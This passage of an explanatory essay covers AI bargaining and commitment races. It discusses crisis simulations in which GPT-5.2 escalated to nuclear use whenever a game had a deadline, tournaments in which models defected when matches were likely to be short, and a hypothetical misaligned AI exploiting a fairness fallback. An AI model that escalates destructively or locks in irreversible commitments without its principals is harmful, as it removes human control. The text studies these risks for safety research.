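| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently on average when games had a deadline. Claude's record got worse largely because of this change in GPT-5.2, which it beat in all three games without a deadline and lost to in all three with one. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of those without. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war, but both times the simulation's random accidents had turned a lesser strike or threat into a full attack. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

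In one game the models competed for a mineral concession that would go entirely to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won. Claude could infer little about the last round from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint, as one would expect if that restraint depended on having more rounds to play.

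GPT-5.2 played only twelve games against other models. If its six wins had fallen at random among them, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. It also played Gemini, the weakest player overall, in five of its eight games with a deadline but in only one of the four without.

The two groups of games differed in more than the deadline, as Payne acknowledges. In one scenario with a deadline, each side read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, the leaders read that defeat meant imprisonment or execution. These statements could themselves have led models to escalate. But neither side faced destruction in the mineral race or the standoff, and GPT-5.2 won all four of its games in those scenarios. A deadline effect therefore seems likely for this model, but to measure it, researchers would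 need to run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline.

The games provide less evidence about bargaining, because their rules rewarded escalation and included no negotiated settlement that would end the game. Under those rules, no model ever chose any of the eight actions that give ground. That pattern is still a concern, because two agents that never concede behave like the obstinate parties in Abreu and Gul's model and may never agree. The models also couldn't bind themselves, so a model that threatened retaliation on one turn was free to do nothing on the next. Opponents backed down after only 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats.

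High credibility didn't always prevent escalation either. In the one game that Claude played against itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they were using nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. GPT-5.2 also trusted its own copy, but that game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. These results are compatible because being believed helps with threats as well as promises, but a single game of each kind can't show how often either outcome would happen.

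A state that deployed an agent would write its own instructions for it, probably retrain the model, and surround it with advisers, checks and rival agencies. In the simulation, the models played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them "unpredictable" and fond of dramatic gestures, and losing had no consequences outside the game. Payne says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The results are more useful as a warning to anyone testing models for less extreme kinds of authority. A model that is cautious when the exercise has no clear end may behave very differently when it has one.

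### When any round may be the last

With a fixed deadline, the parties know which round is the last. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in which each match instead had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models were given that probability. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0.

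The restraint inequality from the section on repetition gives a prediction. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains 2 points now. If the partner then defects for ever, it costs 2 points in every later round. Cooperation is therefore worth preserving only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The two more advanced models that appeared in all three conditions responded very differently:

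| Chance that the match ends after each round | Expected loss from permanent retaliation, against a gain of 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 6 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini behaved roughly as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when it had the least reason to, and it scored badly as a result. After each phase of a tournament, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third of five phases.

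The models also wrote an explanation for each of their nearly 32,000 moves. In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini once calculated the average match length as four rounds instead of the correct 1.33, and cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such mistakes as evidence that the written reasoning shaped the choice. That is plausible, but a model could also produce a faulty explanation for a move it would have made anyway.

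The tournaments tested each of these conditions only once, with small models that are now old. The prompts told the models to maximise their scores and stated the chance of the game ending, whereas a real negotiator usually has to guess whether a relationship will last. The results still show that a model can understand that an interaction will probably be short and act on that ruthlessly, and that another model given the same prompt may not.

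The two studies together make it harder to predict which models will do this. In the tournaments, Google's model responded strongly to a short future and OpenAI's didn't. In the nuclear crises, which used later models from both companies, it was the other way round. The difference could come from the models, the games or the contrast between a random ending and a fixed one. Whatever the cause, a principal can't safely assume that an agent will respond the same way to the end of a different kind of dealing, or after an upgrade.

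### Testing for irreversible commitments

Neither study tested whether a model would choose to bind itself permanently. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test this more directly. Its April 2026 agenda proposes looking for cases in which models recommend or make irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. The Center also wants to know whether models fail to gather relevant information before a high-stakes decision, even when they have the time and tools. That would be close to the mistake that a commitment race encourages.

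The tests are meant to start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that can delegate to other agents, and finally to richer environments, including Payne's crisis simulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and it doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones. It also worries that training models to avoid hasty commitments could make them too slow to accept useful ones.

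Some of the planned tests will cover cases in which the user asks for an irreversible commitment. These may be the most informative, because strategic delegation gives principals a reason to ask for one. A model that talks its principal out of a reckless commitment would help a government that had misjudged its rival. But a government that wanted to look immovable would see the same caution as a defect and could choose a different model.

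## Fast development, and the order in which capabilities arrive

Two rivals may face a commitment race one year and not the next, even if their aims and the stakes stay the same. If their AI systems can lock in a demand but can't check what the other side has locked in, they are like Schelling's bargainers, each of whom signs an offer before the other's letter arrives. If both sides later become able to check almost instantly, neither is likely to lock in a demand without knowing that it conflicts with the other's. So the danger depends partly on the order in which AI systems gain these abilities and on how much time passes between them.

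Clifton sees some reason to hope that AGIs would be unusually good at avoiding conflict. They could let a rival examine copies of them until it understood their commitments, or two of them could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But he gives three reasons why they might fight anyway:

- Competitive pressure. Early in a takeoff with several AGIs, the systems may be opaque to one another. Each could design a more transparent successor, but if this is slow and difficult, it may fall dangerously behind a rival that skips the work.
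- Harm before understanding. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design successors, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee where their own reasoning will lead. They may then be little better than people at settling disputes.
- Limits on disclosure. A complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running expensive simulations. The rival may also be unable to confirm that what it has been shown is genuine.

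Competitive pressure can stop two sides from taking a step that would help both. Suppose each side's transparency would cut both sides' expected losses from war by 8, but a side that stops to build it while its rival presses on loses 12 to that rival. If both sides build it, neither falls behind and each gains 16. If only one does, that side ends up 4 worse off and its rival gains 20. Each side does better by not building it, whatever the other does, so neither builds it.

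Competitive pressure and missing abilities may disappear as the technology matures. Limits on disclosure may last longer, and Clifton illustrates them with a far-future meeting between whole civilisations of AGIs. He applies these three reasons to two problems, private information and the inability to promise peace. A third problem, incompatible commitments, would remain even with perfect credibility and openness, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others will commit to.

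### Harm, then commitment, then verification

The order that most favours a commitment race looks like this, with invented dates:

| From | New ability | Position of the two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Each can do the other severe harm | Tense, but either side can still back down |
| Month 6 | Each can bind itself irrevocably to a demand | Each can lock in a demand without knowing the other's |
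| Month 18 | Each can confirm the other's commitments within hours | A side that hasn't yet committed can see a clash coming and avoid it |

The parties race to lock in their demands between months 6 and 18. A party that commits in month 12 gains little leverage at first, because its rival can't yet confirm the commitment. But the party knows it will be able to prove the commitment in month 18, and if the rival hasn't made its own by then, the rival will have to give way.

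This order is plausible because a party can bind itself without help, whereas verification needs cooperation. To convince a rival, a party has to open its systems to inspection and also show that it has no second system with different instructions. It would be safer if verification came before binding commitments, because the parties could then check each other's commitments from the start. It would also be safer if the power to do severe harm came last, because the parties could survive their early clashes and learn from them.

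Fast development shortens the dangerous period proportionally only if verification speeds up by the same factor. If everything went four times as fast, the twelve months would shrink to three. But suppose six of those months went on technical research and the other six on people negotiating access to each other's data centres, which AI does not speed up. The period would then last seven and a half months. In that time, AI systems working four times as fast would do 30 months' worth of work at the old pace, compared with 12 before.

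Even after month 18, each check takes some time. Suppose two parties each plan to commit at a random moment within a period of T days, and either will yield if it learns of the other's commitment first. If the verification delay is D days, they clash whenever their chosen moments fall less than D days apart, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − D/T)².

With a delay of ten days and a period of 100 days, they clash 19% of the time. If competition shortens the period to 20 days, they clash 75% of the time. Cutting the delay to one day would then reduce that to about 10%. The chance of a clash depends on the delay relative to the spread of the dates on which the parties would commit, so better verification achieves little if the parties also hurry more. It achieves nothing if a party refuses to look, as a party in a race may prefer to do.

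### Close races and successive releases

Torges applies similar reasoning to AI developers, who have to choose how their systems will bargain. If one developer is clearly ahead, the follower can see the leader's choice and has reason to adapt to it, because a mismatch would hurt both. In a close race, each commits to a choice before seeing the other's, so they are in effect choosing simultaneously. If developers release a series of improved versions, they play a repeated game.

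In the earlier example of two developers who need compatible systems, each got 3 under its preferred arrangement, 2 under the other's and 0 if they failed to match. If one developer chooses first, the other can adapt and get 2. If the race is close and both choose at once, randomising so that neither can gain by changing its odds, each insists on its own arrangement three times in five. They then fail to match 52% of the time, and each can expect only 1.2, which is less than even the follower would have got by adapting.

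Torges concludes that coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer has a clear lead, but he adds that such a developer may be gaining a decisive strategic advantage anyway. The Lag-Attack-Defense model has a similar implication, because a long lag tends to leave the leader without rivals. A lead large enough to settle which developer adapts to the other may therefore also leave the leader with no one to coordinate with.

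Visible commitments can help in a close race. If one developer can prove that it has committed to an arrangement before the other has chosen, the other does best to go along with it. But the ability to commit is dangerous when the proof arrives too late to affect the other's choice.

The pace of development also affects how many mistakes developers can correct. If they release a new version every quarter during two years of gradual progress, they have eight chances to notice that their systems bargain badly with each other, compared with one if they jump to highly capable systems within three months. They could release new versions more often, but people would still need time to work out what went wrong, and weaker systems may not show the faults that matter later.

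Torges suggests creating some of this experience artificially, through tournaments or shared training environments where different laboratories' systems meet before release. Governments could also require developers to test each new system against existing ones in isolation, which would push later developers to adapt to the first. He recognises that developers might then race to release first so that others have to adapt to them.

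### Can separate systems learn the same idea of fairness?

A system learns to bargain with the partners it meets in training, because failing to reach agreement usually lowers its reward. Torges argues that two systems developed independently may therefore bargain well with their training partners but badly with each other. One might learn that offering 30 units out of 100 is acceptable, while the other learns to reject anything below 40.

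His evidence is an analogy with people. In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to divide a sum of money, and if the other (the responder) rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Torges cites a 2005 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which average offers from Western university students were usually between 42% and 48%, whereas average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. A review of many such experiments found systematic differences between cultures in responders' behaviour, but not in proposers'.

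These studies show that groups can learn different standards, but they provide less evidence about what happens when the groups meet. In most studies of play between cultures, people cooperated less than they did within their own culture. Torges calls this weak evidence, because people may simply distrust strangers.

Using similar methods may make developers' AI systems compatible without anyone planning it, but doesn't guarantee it. Stastny and colleagues found with their small agents that separate training runs can produce different conventions even when the method is the same. Developers might avoid such differences by all buying the same bargaining software from a third party, but even systems that behave alike can be incompatible. Two systems that have both learned to hold out for 60 will clash every time they meet, unless somebody has trained them against opponents like themselves.

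If later, more capable systems were left to choose a common standard, they would have to bargain over it before they could use it to bargain, because, as Torges points out, any standard will favour one side. If they disagreed about how to settle that dispute, they would face the same problem again. Some systems may be reasonable enough to look together for principles that both sides can accept, but their training won't necessarily favour this.

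### Programs that read each other

Even rivals that will never meet again can sometimes cooperate if each can see how the other will decide. The standard example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. With Conitzer's payoffs, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, build on a solution that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, known as program equilibrium. It works as follows:

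1. Each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before acting.
2. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.
3. The two programs compare code, find that it matches, and cooperate. Each player gets 2.
4. If either player had submitted anything else, the other's program would have found a mismatch and defected, leaving the deviating player with at most 1.

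Neither player can gain by switching programs, and neither needs a reputation. But a single stray character in one program would make both defect. Some more tolerant versions cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, and others simulate the other program and copy what it does.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, adds that even an agent that cares only about what its actions cause can use these programs, because they actually read each other. This requires code that a rival can understand, proof that the code shown is the code that will act, and time to read it before acting. The proof and the time would be missing in the dangerous period described above.

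Program equilibrium also solves an easier problem than the one in a commitment race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can agree that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, but when two parties divide a resource, there are many good outcomes and they disagree about which to choose. Suppose A's program accepts only a 60–40 split in A's favour and otherwise fights, while B's program does the same for a 60–40 split in B's favour. They will fight even though each can read the other's code perfectly.

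### Telling a rival only what it needs to know

Disclosure could prevent some wars caused by private information, but a party may have good reasons to keep its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could measure the army's strength, but they would also find a weak point whose location Country 2 keeps secret.

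For example, suppose the territory is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10. Country 2 would win 70% of the time if strong and 30% if weak, so war is worth 60 to a strong Country 2 and 20 to a weak one. If Country 1 offers 60, it avoids war and keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when Country 2 is weak but gets a war worth only 20 when Country 2 is strong. When the chance of a strong opponent is 60%, the low offer is worth 44 on average, which is more than 40, so Country 1 makes the low offer and there is a 60% chance of war.

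If they instead divided the territory according to Country 2's true chance of winning, Country 2 would get 70 or 30, 10 more than before in either case, and Country 1 would average 46. Both would gain, but only if Country 1 didn't use what the inspectors had learned to attack the weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to commit to disclosing only if the other side has already committed to the agreed split and to not exploiting the weak point. Clifton also suggests that AIs could send copies of themselves to inspect one another and report only what the bargain requires.

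DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such commitments can sustain any feasible outcome, including efficient ones, that gives each agent at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it while keeping their own information private. But the proof assumes disclosures that nobody can fake and commitments that can respond to each other, and DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that existing systems lacked these abilities. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, the result allows many outcomes without showing which one the agents would reach.

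### Making failure less destructive

Safe Pareto improvements try to limit the damage if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 plan, that the rough idea is to reduce the losses from conflict while bargaining as if those losses were unchanged. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair.

Simulated conflict is one of his examples. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units. Each would lose 100 units fighting a war, and the winner would take the disputed units, so the winner would break even and the loser would be down 100. They could agree beforehand that if talks fail, they will simulate the war and give the disputed units to whichever side wins the simulation. The winner would then gain 100 and the loser would lose nothing, so each would be 100 better off than after a real war.

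The two sides need a simulation that both trust, which means revealing a good deal about their strength, and a way to bind the loser to hand over the units. They also must not raise their demands because a simulation is available. Suppose A would win nine wars in ten. A real war would still leave A with an average of −10, so A would gladly accept an even split, which would give B 50. A simulated war would be worth 90 to A. If A could treat that as its fallback in bargaining, it would refuse any smaller share, and B would be left with about 10. B should therefore agree to the simulation only if A can prove that it will demand no more than before.

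Another example is the surrogate goal. An AI designs its successor to care about something new slightly more than about its original goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the new thing instead. Clifton describes an AI that responds to a threat to simulate clouds as it would to a threat against its overseer's deepest values. If someone carries out the cloud threat, the only result is simulated clouds.

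Even if such a change would make everyone better off, some parties may not want to join in. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) give conditions under which every party would want to, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Their arrangement leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the opening section's example, two parties that had both committed to 60 would get at least 40 each instead of nothing. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of their work, stresses that the agents must be sufficiently transparent to each other.

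The same example shows why unchanged demands matter here too. A party that could count on getting 40 after a clash would have no reason to hold back, because committing to 60 would get it 60 against a soft opponent and 40 against a hard one, while holding back would get it 50 and 40. If it then met an opponent that had not joined the arrangement, its bolder demand could start a real conflict.

DiGiovanni's agenda leaves several questions open:

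- Timing. The 2025 result assumes that agents commit independently of one another. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives without this assumption, but he wants to check what happens when one agent announces its commitment first. If such arrangements are harder to reach after somebody has moved, waiting too long could rule them out.
- Opponents who refuse. The result assumes that an agent does not expect those who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part. DiGiovanni doubts that this always holds, because an opponent might respond to crude signals, such as whether an agent uses these arrangements at all.
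- Proof about what would have happened. An agent has to verify what its opponent would have demanded in other circumstances, which is harder than reading what it does demand. Surrogate goals might make this easier, because an opponent could check the goal itself.
- The meaning of unchanged demands. An AI might demand 60 whether or not its opponent takes part, but have demanded only 50 if it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether this should count as a change.

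Surrogate goals may also have to be adopted before any other bargaining commitment. An AI that sets its demands first, knowing that its successor will have a surrogate goal, has little to lose from the threats those demands provoke and so little reason to be moderate. Early developers or AIs could therefore unintentionally rule out surrogate goals by making commitments in the wrong order.

Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings back the original dispute in a milder form. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a later 2026 post on this obstacle, the temptation to demand more, and the wish to signal aggressiveness.

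In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) try to relax what verification has to achieve by studying safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the fact. Such commitments could be useful when agents can't yet inspect each other in advance, although the agents would still need a reason to expect that everyone will keep their promises until the check.

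### Would superintelligent systems solve the problem themselves?

Some people think commitment races would trouble only agents much less capable than the ones that could fight over the future. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, for example, argues that a superintelligence would face no real time pressure. The essay is mainly about distant AIs that bargain by simulating one another. Such an AI can think for as long as it likes before it looks at what others have committed to, and commit just before it looks. It would know that others were doing the same, so it would choose a demand likely to be compatible with theirs.

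The essay adds a graded punishment in case the demands still overlap. Suppose two AIs each commit to 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so a small overlap costs little. More generally, if both demand d%, each keeps

(200 − 3d)%.

At 60% each keeps 20%, and at two thirds nothing is left. The rule therefore works well only for AIs that predict each other closely. It also requires harms that the parties can inflict in small, measured amounts.

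In April 2025 the essay's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An AI could add an exception and yield to rivals that had made themselves immovable before they could have known about it. The exception seems harmless, because it can't have encouraged those rivals. But if many AIs reason this way, rivals benefit from making themselves immovable before they can know about the exception, and the race returns. The author now relies more on graded punishment to stop small overlaps from becoming disasters. A commenter replied that if most immovable bargainers had made themselves immovable in order to exploit others, the others would learn to refuse all of them.

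The claim about time pressure is also much weaker for rivals on Earth, because while one laboratory's AI is thinking, another's can commit and make sure everyone hears about it.

DiGiovanni shares some of the optimism and expects that "smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall", partly because more opponents will accept fair demands than aggressive ones, which makes fair demands less risky. But he objects to arguments that treat this outcome as nearly certain.

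One such argument is that a sensible agent would make its commitments conditional, or become updateless and follow whatever policy a wiser version of its earlier self would have chosen. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent careless commitments. For example, an agent that bound itself to Nash's formula only because it had never thought of Kalai-Smorodinsky could correct the mistake. But an agent still has reason not to let its demand depend on its opponent's, because the opponent could exploit any escape clause. If both agents refuse to adjust, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, however carefully each has thought.

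Another argument relies on Yudkowsky's policy of refusing unfair demands some of the time. DiGiovanni replies that this policy reliably avoids conflict only if nearly all powerful agents adopt it, or if opponents choose their demands in response to it. An agent that commits to a fair demand is itself refusing to adjust to its opponent, so it can't be confident that its opponent will adjust to it.

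He also sees no strong reason to expect that all powerful agents will converge on the same policy. Capable agents should converge on the best method for many problems, but in bargaining the best method depends on the opponents, and two AIs may have learned from different ones. Even if they accept the same theory of rational choice, they may describe the situation differently or give weight to different evidence.

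Yudkowsky has also suggested a fallback for agents that disagree about fairness. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair, then offers a series of alternatives, each slightly worse for the other side and worse still for itself, until they find one that both accept. In his example, an agent begins with 100 for each, then offers 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 for itself and 98 for the other. An agent can't gain by insisting on a more selfish idea of fairness, and the two should reach an agreement without going to war.

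DiGiovanni thinks this works if both AIs agree to it, but that one might refuse. In his example, a misaligned AI expects its friendly opponent to back down. If the misaligned AI accepts the fallback, the friendly one has less to fear from a clash and may demand more, so the misaligned AI opts out. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the fallback. Safe Pareto improvements need the same kind of proof, which may not be available early in a takeoff.

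A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay asked why people shouldn't leave all this to the AIs, which will be better at bargaining theory and will know the strategic situation at the time. DiGiovanni accepts that some of it can wait. But he thinks commitment races are unusual enough that early AGIs may handle them badly even if they are good at other things, and that people might build bad commitments into those AGIs before asking them for advice. According to the agenda, as of April 2026 DiGiovanni had found models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. This is weak evidence, since it is one researcher's informal impression and later models may do much better.

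The optimists are mostly talking about mature superintelligence, while DiGiovanni is talking about the systems that come before it, so both could be right. A superintelligence might know how to avoid a clash and still inherit a demand that an earlier system had made irrevocable. For the early period, DiGiovanni proposes, at a minimum, telling AIs to be cautious about difficult questions of decision theory when they may have to act without consulting people, and making sure that the people they do consult understand the problem.
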